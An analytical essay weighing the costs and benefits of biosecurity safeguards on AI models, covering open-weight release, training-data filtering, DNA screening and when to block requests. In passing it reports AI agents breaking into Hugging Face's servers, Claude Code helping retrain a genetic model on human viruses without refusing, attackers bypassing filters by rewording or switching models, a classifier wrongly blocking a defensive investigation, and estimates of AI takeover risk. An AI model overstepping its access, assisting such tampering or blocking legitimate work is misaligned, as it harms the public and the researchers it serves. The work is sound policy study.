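The risk might grow in steps instead of smoothly. If one step a year doubles the total risk, and open-weight models reach each step four months late, then half of the risk is exclusive for four months of the year and none of it is for the other eight. The average w is 17%, close to the 21% for smooth growth. So whether the risk grows in steps or smoothly matters less than whether it will keep growing. For novices making known viruses, it may not grow much more. Skilled teams that want to design new viruses probably have more to gain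 from future models, but they are also the attackers filters are least likely to stop.

### Whether the remaining protection is worth having

SecureBio argues that even the most robust safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. If w is 21%, safeguards that stop 95% of attackers remove about 20% of the added risk. Even that reduction would save about 2,000 lives a year in GovAI's main scenario, which has 10,000 expected deaths a year. SecureBio's claim is much stronger in the fixed-level case, because w eventually falls to zero.

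But novices may find large open-weight models hard to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer's memory. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer graphics processors match the frontier's performance within a year. If a novice could use only his own computer, the frontier's lead over the models he could run would be up to 12 months instead of four. With risk doubling every year, w would then be as high as 50%.

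This is probably too optimistic, because a novice can rent a server or pay a company that hosts open models. AI tools also reduce the skill required. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone with no expertise in biology used Claude Code to retrain Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences, on viruses that infect humans. Evo 2's developers had left such data out for safety. The retraining took one weekend, and Claude Code never refused to help. GovAI thinks the retrained model poses little risk, since other public biology models already outperform it, but the experiment weakens the argument that tampering is too difficult for amateurs.

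A second reply is that a company can monitor the models it hosts, whereas nobody can monitor a model on a private computer in the same way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could detect the possible weapons work it reported in September 2026 partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

Monitoring only helps if some attackers keep using closed models when they could switch, and the cases described earlier suggest that some people do. The bird flu researcher turned to weaker versions of Claude. In the chikungunya case, however, a platform passed rejected requests to more permissive models. Companies that host open-weight models could also monitor how they are used, but an attacker can choose a host that doesn't.

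The third reply is that a few months' delay gives society time to prepare. RAND (2026) warns that several of the nine measures in its defence strategy work less well if the United States acts alone, and that some will take years to build. A four-month delay is short by comparison. Suppose good DNA screening will be ready in two years and closed-model safeguards postpone the danger by four months. The public is then exposed for 20 months instead of 24, so the safeguards prevent a sixth of the risk over the period.

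The fixed-level calculation already includes those four months, so adding them as "time to prepare" would count them twice. They bring an additional benefit only if someone uses them to finish the defences sooner. For example, a government could speed up its screening rules if tests of a closed model showed what open models would soon be able to do.

### When open release could be worth its expected deaths

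Open-weight models also have benefits to weigh against their risks. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that they strengthen defenders and let outsiders find and fix flaws. CBS News gives an example from cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because Claude's safeguards wrongly classified the investigation as an attack.

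The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offers a more unusual defence of open release, since he accepts that it could kill many people. His *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing their weights would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-protected closed models had such abilities.

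He starts from COVID-19's death toll, which he puts at around 30 million, and a rise of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the yearly chance of such a pandemic. A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so to reach his total he needs either a rise of about 0.33 points or some chance of much deadlier events, and he stresses that most of the expected harm comes from rare extremes. His figure is ten times GovAI's and about twice the average implied by Righetti's simulations.

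Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which makes the damage $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same model would. He doubts that they would, so he considers open release harmful on ordinary costs and benefits.

He nevertheless thinks it is probably worthwhile overall, because he expects much larger dangers from later AI systems. He puts the chance that AI takes control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20% of the population. Open weights let researchers outside the leading companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, which could help them learn to make later systems safe. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

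The scale of these numbers largely explains his conclusion. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths. Reducing that by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset the deaths he expects open release to cause in a year. But a change that small could easily go the other way. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, open release would be harmful on both counts. The argument depends much more on the direction of a small, unmeasured effect than on the number of deaths from biological weapons.

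Because the deaths are a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain, he doesn't campaign for open release. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it at this level of capability. But he wants companies to keep their safety commitments, and he calls releasing such models without serious testing unacceptable.

He expects open release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks it probably also becomes harmful once they can significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons. This condition resembles CB-2, and Anthropic was no longer fully certain in 2026 that its best models were below CB-2. With a lag of four to seven months behind closed models, an open-weight model could meet the condition within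 a year of the first closed model to do so. Better access to closed models for safety researchers would also weaken his case for open release, because they would need open weights less.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss used o3 as its main comparison. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could substantially help people make weapons if an attacker got the most out of it. If his doubts were justified, gpt-oss being no more dangerous than o3 was less reassuring than OpenAI suggested.

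### Filtering the training data

Developers could make open-weight models safer by filtering the most dangerous material out of their training data. A developer runs a classifier over the collected text and removes, for example, papers on making pathogens more transmissible. A well-filtered model should lack the knowledge that a model trained to refuse still has. Greenblatt guesses that filtering or similar methods could cut the risk from open models by a factor of two or three.

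Screening training text takes little computing compared with training a model. Suppose a developer screens 15 trillion tokens of text with a one-billion-parameter classifier, at two operations per parameter per token. That takes 3 × 10²² operations, or about 0.6% of the 4.9 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

Lost knowledge is a more serious drawback. A virologist who relies on a filtered open-weight model would lose help with the same subjects as an attacker would. A developer can loosen a classifier's settings, but to restore lost knowledge it would have to train the model further or maintain a second, unfiltered version for vetted scientists.

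Filtering seems to remove more dangerous ability when it is more thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. o4-mini has similar general ability but was trained on the full collections. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the halving had no substantial effect. This isn't surprising, since a model can learn most facts from the half that remains.

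Stricter filtering has worked better in specialised models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested it on protein models and found that it reduced the targeted abilities while largely preserving others. The effect didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, but according to the institute, undoing strict filtering often takes significantly more computing power than undoing refusal training.

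An attacker may still be able to afford "significantly more." A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of biology, about as much text as 3,000 long books, would therefore take 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations. A high-end graphics processor running 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 88 hours, which would cost about $175 at $2 an hour. A well-funded group could afford this even if the real cost were a hundred times higher. For a novice, finding the right texts and knowing how to use them are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

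An attacker may not need to retrain a model that can search the web. A capable model can still find and read a paper it never saw in training. Filtering training data therefore protects best against help that isn't written down in one place, such as advice on why an experiment failed.

Even imperfect filtering would make closed-model safeguards more valuable. If it reduced the danger of open-weight models to a share k of what it would otherwise be, then:

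w = 1 − k × 2^(−L/D)

If closed models lead by four months and danger doubles every year, halving the danger from open-weight models raises w from 21% to 60%, and cutting it to a third raises w to 74%. Filters on closed models would then prevent about three times as much harm, at no extra cost to the companies that run them.

However, all the leading open-weight developers would have to take part, because attackers can choose the most useful model available. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the closed model and its developer halves its danger by filtering, while a rival model ten months behind is unfiltered. The filtered model would add 40% as much risk as the closed model, and the rival would add 56%. An attacker would choose the rival, so w would be 44% instead of 60%.

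## Putting the terms together and choosing how strict to be

The yearly benefit of safeguards is the harm that unprotected models would add, multiplied by the stopping rate (r) and the exclusive share (w). Developers produce this benefit jointly, because an attacker blocked by one can try another. If three developers protect equally capable models and one drops its filters, most attackers can switch to that developer's model. Each of the three could therefore claim nearly the whole benefit, and adding up their claims would count it nearly three times. The calculation below counts the joint benefit once and compares it with the combined costs of all the protected developers.

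### A worked example

Suppose the protected providers together spend $30 billion a year on inference and launch three major models. The table gives a low and a high estimate of what their safeguards cost everyone, including scientists and other users.

| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| Staff, testing and vetting | $50 million | $300 million |
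| Blocked research | $130 million | $9.9 billion |
| Delayed launches | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| Total | $480 million | $14.1 billion |

In the low estimate, filters add 1% to the cost of inference, the companies employ about 100 people on safeguards, and biosecurity safeguards delay no launches. Verified access recovers 54% of the $288 million in lost research hours. In the high estimate, filters add 5%, the companies employ 600 people, and safeguards delay each launch by eight weeks, at a cost of $100 million a week. The $9.9 billion is the part of the ambitious estimate for delayed medicines that remains after verified access.

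The next table is an illustration, and none of its three cases is a forecast.

| Case | Added yearly harm | r | w | Benefit | Benefit minus low costs | Benefit minus high costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $12 billion | 0.2 | 0.02 | $48 million | −$0.43 billion | −$14.1 billion |
| Middle | $120 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 | $12 billion | +$11.5 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Strong | $120 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | $54 billion | +$53.5 billion | +$39.9 billion |

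The $120 billion comes from the web summary of Righetti's work at GovAI. An r of 0.5 is halfway between the 77% and 23% in the earlier example, which differed depending on whether novices or skilled teams posed most of the risk. A w of 0.2 fits closed models that lead open-weight models by four months while the danger doubles every year. In the weak case, the harm is a tenth as large, most attackers are skilled, and open-weight models already supply nearly all the help. In the strong case, most attackers are novices, and open-weight models can supply only half of the added danger.

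Safeguards break even when r × w equals their cost divided by the harm. With $120 billion of harm, the break-even value is 0.4% at the low costs and about 12% at the high costs. The middle case has an r × w of 10%, which is far above the first value and just below the second. With $12 billion of harm, the break-even values are 4% and 118%. Since r × w can't exceed 100%, even perfect safeguards wouldn't be worth the high costs if the harm were that small.

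At the low costs and the middle r × w, safeguards would still break even with added harm of only $4.8 billion a year. At $24 trillion per epidemic, the figure implied by GovAI's summary, that is equivalent to an added 1 in 5,000 chance of an epidemic each year.

Delayed medicines account for most of the high costs. If blocked research cost only $130 million, the high total would fall to about $4.3 billion, and the middle case would show a gain of $7.7 billion. High costs and low harm are less likely to occur together than the table suggests, because a model that made early drug research ten times faster would probably also help an expert attacker more.

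Using one r and one w for all attackers can make the middle case look too good. Suppose lone novices account for $96 billion of the harm, with r at 95% and w at 5%, and skilled teams account for $24 billion, with r at 5% and w at 50%. Then:

benefit = $96 billion × 0.95 × 0.05 + $24 billion × 0.05 × 0.50 = $5.2 billion

Multiplying the average r (77%) by the average w (14%) would give $12.9 billion, two and a half times as much. This figure is higher because filters in this example work best on people who can get the same help elsewhere.

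### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much the yearly result changes when each one moves from the low to the high end of its range while the others stay at the middle case.

| Input | Range | Change in the yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm | $10 billion to $1 trillion | $99 billion |
| Exclusive share (w) | 0.02 to 0.5 | $28.8 billion |
| Stopping rate (r) | 0.2 to 0.9 | $16.8 billion |
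| Blocked research | $130 million to $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Delayed launches | $0 to $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing | $300 million to $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Staff, testing and vetting | $50 million to $300 million | $0.25 billion |

Computing comes near the bottom, even though it is the cost that Amodei fears will tempt companies to drop their filters.

The range for harm comes from Righetti's main AI scenario. It is wide because it combines several uncertain numbers. Among reviewers of his model, low and high estimates differed about tenfold for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundredfold for the yearly risk of an epidemic, and a thousandfold for expected deaths. His dollar figures count only deaths, so adding illness, lost schooling and economic damage would raise them.

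Changing one input at a time doesn't show the effect of raising two together. In Righetti's model, raising the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising the share of these graduates who would attempt an attack to one in a million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths to more than 100,000.

More research may not quickly narrow the range of estimates for harm. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether their viruses would work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that groups of human experts diverge enough to make even their estimates an uncertain baseline. Participants also discussed using language models to simulate scarce experts, but the human forecasts used to check the simulated ones would have the same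 uncertainty.

The next two inputs are easier to study. Outside testers can help estimate w by measuring how good open-weight models are at biology, and red teams can help estimate r by timing how long a bypass takes.

### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the effect of safeguards directly. The median expert put the risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if protective measures were also in place. These were a requirement that frontier models be closed, safeguards against jailbreaking, and a law requiring synthetic DNA and RNA companies in major economies to screen customers and orders.

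The measures therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. At $24 trillion per epidemic, that reduction would be worth $204 billion a year, almost four times the benefit in the strong case.

It would be a mistake to credit all of this to the model safeguards. The institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the effect of applying the measures together, and many different splits between them fit the same answer. If screening stops a share s of the added risk and the model measures stop a share m of what is left, then:

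remaining share = (1 − s) × (1 − m)

The remaining share is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 10.5%. The table gives some of the combinations that produce it.

| Share that screening stops (s) | Share that model measures stop (m) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 89% | 0% |

Even if model measures and mandatory screening were each known to stop 68%, the reduction credited to each would depend on which came first. Model measures would remove 0.64 percentage points if governments had not yet required screening, but only 0.21 points if they had.

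Screening also affects attackers who don't use AI, so it probably lowers the background risk. If it cut that risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, half of the remaining 0.4% would come from AI, and the measures would have removed 79% of AI's added risk instead of 89%. The forecasts are also medians of separate answers, so the difference between them may not match the reduction a typical expert expected.

The forecast is also for conditions much more favourable to filters than those of 2026. A requirement to keep frontier models closed would bring w close to 1 if developers everywhere complied. If m were 68% under those conditions, r would also be about 68%. With w at 0.2, the same filters would remove only about 14% of the added risk. The experts' optimism is therefore consistent with the much smaller benefit in the middle case.

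### How DNA screening changes the value of model safeguards

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. These checks are a second line of defence against an attacker who has already got the help he needs from a model.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed described biosecurity as a "swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers each stop some of what the others miss. Removing one layer adds less risk when the others are strong. If screening stopped 70% of the attacks in the middle case, the benefit of model safeguards would fall from $12 billion to $3.6 billion a year. Screening would have to stop more than 96% before that benefit fell below even the low costs.

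Existing screening is unlikely to be that good. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as uneven across the industry. Current systems compare orders with lists of known threats, and CSIS expects them to miss more AI-generated agents over time. A new US federal policy covers scientists with government grants but not other buyers, according to NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes screening all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), including private ones, and requiring suppliers to verify customers and report those who fail the checks.

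Unlike filters on closed models, screening also affects attackers who use open-weight models, so its benefit doesn't shrink with w. If the added harm is $120 billion a year, screening that stopped 30% of attacks would prevent $36 billion of it, three times as much as the model safeguards prevent in the middle case.

In one respect, screening makes model safeguards more valuable, because attackers might ask a model how to evade it. Suppose screening stops 70% of attackers who have no help with evasion but only 30% of those who do. Of 100 attackers, 70 would get past screening with an unprotected model's help and 30 would without it. A filter that reliably blocked questions about evasion, and nothing else, would therefore stop 40 attackers, as long as no other model answered. If nobody screened orders, the same filter would stop none.

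Very few honest scientists need help evading DNA screening, so a filter that refuses these requests blocks little legitimate work. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch with its biology classifiers switched off, the model had almost stopped refusing them. OpenAI corrected this, and the correction probably removed more risk per blocked scientist than a broader restriction on virology would have.

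Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists agreed on the value of combining model safeguards and access controls with synthesis screening. One practical reason, according to RAND's Steph Guerra, is that planners should always assume there are ways around any single measure. Paying for both model-side measures and screening makes sense as long as each still prevents more expected harm than it costs when the other is already in place.

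### When to block a request

Developers can reduce the cost of safeguards by blocking fewer requests. To find the point at which blocking is no longer worthwhile, let p now stand for the probability that a request serves an attack. The value lost by blocking an honest user is c, and the expected harm averted by blocking an attacker is H. Blocking is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × c

Rearranging this gives the rule:

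p > c ÷ (c + H)

In this example, c is $100, about the cost of an hour of a researcher's time, and H is $10 million. H is far smaller than the cost of an epidemic because a single answer barely changes an attacker's chance of causing one. If an epidemic costs $24 trillion, an H of $10 million corresponds to a 1 in 2.4 million increase in that chance.

With these values, the developer should block a type of request if more than about 1 in 100,000 of those requests serves an attack, even though nearly all the people it blocks will be honest.

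That limit applies only if a blocked attacker gets no answer anywhere. If he might get past the filter or use an open-weight model, the developer has to multiply H by r × w. The table shows the result for each of the three cases.

| r × w | H | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no other source of help) | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.45 (strong case) | $4.5 million | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.1 (middle case) | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
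| 0.004 (weak case) | $40,000 | 1 in 400 |

Smaller benefits are therefore a reason to narrow the filter before considering whether to drop it. If the underlying harm were also a tenth as large, as in the weak case, H would be $4,000 and the limit would be 1 in 41. An openly malicious request would still be well above that limit. A developer should drop its filter altogether only if the harm averted by blocking requests above the limit is less than the cost of running the filter plus the value of the honest requests it blocks.

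A classifier's score is not an estimate of p. The score reflects how closely a request resembles the content that the developer's rules cover, and honest virologists write many such requests. To estimate p, the developer also needs a base rate, the share of all biology requests that serve an attack. For rare attacks:

p ≈ base rate × how many times more common the request is among attackers than among honest users

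Suppose the base rate is one in a million. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer should block requests that are more than ten times as common among attackers as among other users. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it should block only those that are more than 100 times as common. A question about how vaccines work would be allowed under either limit, since students and patients often ask it. Nobody knows the true base rate, and if it were one in ten million, both ratios would have to be ten times higher.

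Sending blocked requests to a weaker model lowers the cost of blocking an honest user. If the weaker model's answer preserves 70% of the value, c falls from $100 to $30. With H at $10 million, the limit then falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 333,000, which justifies a broader filter. But if the weaker model also gives an attacker 70% of the help he wanted, H falls by the same proportion and the limit returns to 1 in 100,000. A fallback is therefore a reason to block more only if it preserves a larger share of the value for honest users than for attackers.

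Verified access lowers p. Suppose 1 in 2,000 requests for a certain virology method serves an attack when anyone can ask, but only 1 in 200,000 does when users must first pass a check. At the first three limits in the table, the developer should refuse the public and answer the vetted virologists. At the weak case's limit of 1 in 400, it should answer both.

### Fable 5's safety margin

An example with invented numbers shows how to apply the rule to a safety margin as wide as the one Anthropic gave Fable 5 at launch. Out of a million biology requests, ten serve an attack:

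| Type of request | Number | Serving an attack | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education | 900,000 | 1 | 1 in 900,000 |
| Most professional research | 95,000 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Research closest to weapons work | 5,000 | 6 | 1 in 830 |

The next table values each honest request at $100 and gives the harm averted minus the value lost, for three filters of different breadth.

| What the filter blocks | Result if H is $10 million | Result if H is $1 million |
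|---|---|---|
| All biology | $0 | −$90 million |
| All professional research | +$80 million | −$1 million |
| Only research closest to weapons work | +$59.5 million | +$5.5 million |

The developer should block all professional research if H is $10 million, but only the research closest to weapons work if H is $1 million. Blocking health and educational questions would be worthwhile only if H exceeded $90 million.

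Anthropic could still defend its launch filter, because it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate these groups and the alternative was to delay the whole model. That defence no longer applied to health and educational questions once the company could distinguish them from dual-use research. The August revision therefore moved in the direction the rule recommends.

In the revision, Anthropic moved the cut-off and also retrained the classifier, which it says became better at detecting subtle differences between benign and dual-use requests. In the example, with H at $10 million, a developer would gain $80 million per million requests if its classifier could separate health questions from professional research, but nothing from changing the cut-off on a classifier that couldn't.

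These tables understate the value of the safety margin because attackers can reword their requests to look more innocent, and a margin catches some of the reworded requests. If half of the six attack requests closest to weapons work got past the narrowest filter, its result at an H of $1 million would fall from $5.5 million to $2.5 million. The narrowest filter would still be the best of the three, but a developer whose red team found that rewording nearly always worked would have good reason to keep a wider margin.

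After August, Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the rule gives some reason to treat these subjects differently. H is probably highest in virology because viruses, unlike toxins, can spread. In molecular design, c may be very high because so much drug discovery depends on it. A developer that wanted to narrow its filter further might therefore start with molecular design, unless its tests showed that the model could help an expert design a new weapon. For virology, verified access seems better than a looser public filter.

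Righetti similarly argues that the size of the overall risk "demands action, but not overreaction". He compares targeted safeguards to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

### Whether extreme risks defeat the calculation

Expected-value accounting may seem unsuitable for an event that has never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can base their judgements on decades of incident data, whereas the rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. Biosecurity experts therefore have to base their judgements on hypothetical attacks.

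A small chance of an extreme outcome can also outweigh the rest of the expected harm. If one in 100 epidemics killed a billion people instead of 2 million, the average death toll would rise to about 12 million, and the added harm would rise from $120 billion to about $720 billion a year. The benefit in the middle case would then be $72 billion, far above even the high costs.

The evidence is mixed on whether to give such extremes a lot of weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of pandemics that would kill more than 1% of humanity. Domain experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic of that size to be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than in 2023–2030, nearly double. In a world of eight billion people, that increase means at least 136,000 more expected deaths a year, over 13 times GovAI's estimate. However, the forecast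 isn't specific to AI, and the same experts expected the risk to decline after 2050. Righetti found that forecasters, especially subject-matter experts, considered human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies. He suggests that a virus that deadly may be much harder to make on purpose.

But a worse catastrophe doesn't make a filter harder to get past. In the weak case, multiplying the harm by six raises the benefit from $48 million to $288 million, which is still less than the low cost estimate. Someone very worried about extreme epidemics would do more good in that case by improving DNA screening or getting open-weight developers to filter their training data.

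People who want to give catastrophes extra weight can also do so explicitly by multiplying the benefit by a factor they choose. In the weak case, the factor would have to be ten to justify the low costs and almost 300 to justify the high ones. A developer that refuses to choose a factor still has to make this tradeoff when it decides which requests to block.

Extreme risks affect the costs of filters as well as the benefits. Suppose natural pandemics kill an average of 400,000 people a year over the long run, and blocked research makes vaccines and treatments slightly worse, so that 0.1% more people die. At $12 million per death, those 400 extra deaths would cost $4.8 billion a year, or 40% of the benefit in the middle case. Counting the worst attacks but ignoring the worst natural outbreaks would therefore make filters look better than they are.

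### Who should set the price of lost research

A developer that chooses c is deciding how much other people's work is worth, though it will never see most of that work. It also has a financial interest in the choice, because it loses little when a university laboratory can't finish a project but could lose a great deal if its model contributed to an attack.

However, every filter implies a dollar value for an honest request, whether or not the developer states it. At the threshold for blocking, c is approximately p × H. If a developer blocks requests with a p of one in a million, and H is $1 million, it is treating an honest request as worth no more than $1. A virologist who loses an hour's work would probably disagree, but can't challenge the developer's assumptions unless they are published.

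Companies already publish comparable figures for harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Righetti quotes it, treats harm as severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If companies also published the value they place on lost research, scientists could challenge that figure without the classifier's rules being revealed to attackers.

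Scientists know best what a blocked request is worth. Guerra told RAND that scientists need to help develop the solutions, because safeguards will work only if they remain useful for beneficial research. She cites the managed-access systems for human genome data, which protect privacy without shutting out legitimate researchers. But scientists shouldn't set c alone, because they have an incentive to set it too high. They would bear most of the burden of a strict filter and only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

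A government agency could take both groups into account, much as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency does when it sets a value for preventing a death. It could publish a range for c in each field and leave developers to estimate p from their own traffic. But agencies tend to move more slowly than AI companies, and this one would need regular evidence from blocked researchers to keep its figures current.

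The choice of price, c, can matter as much as the estimate of harm, H. If H is $1 million, a c of $10 gives a limit of 1 in 100,000, and a c of $1,000 gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000. In the Fable 5 example, a developer using $10 would block all professional biology research, while one using $1,000 would block only the research closest to weapons work.
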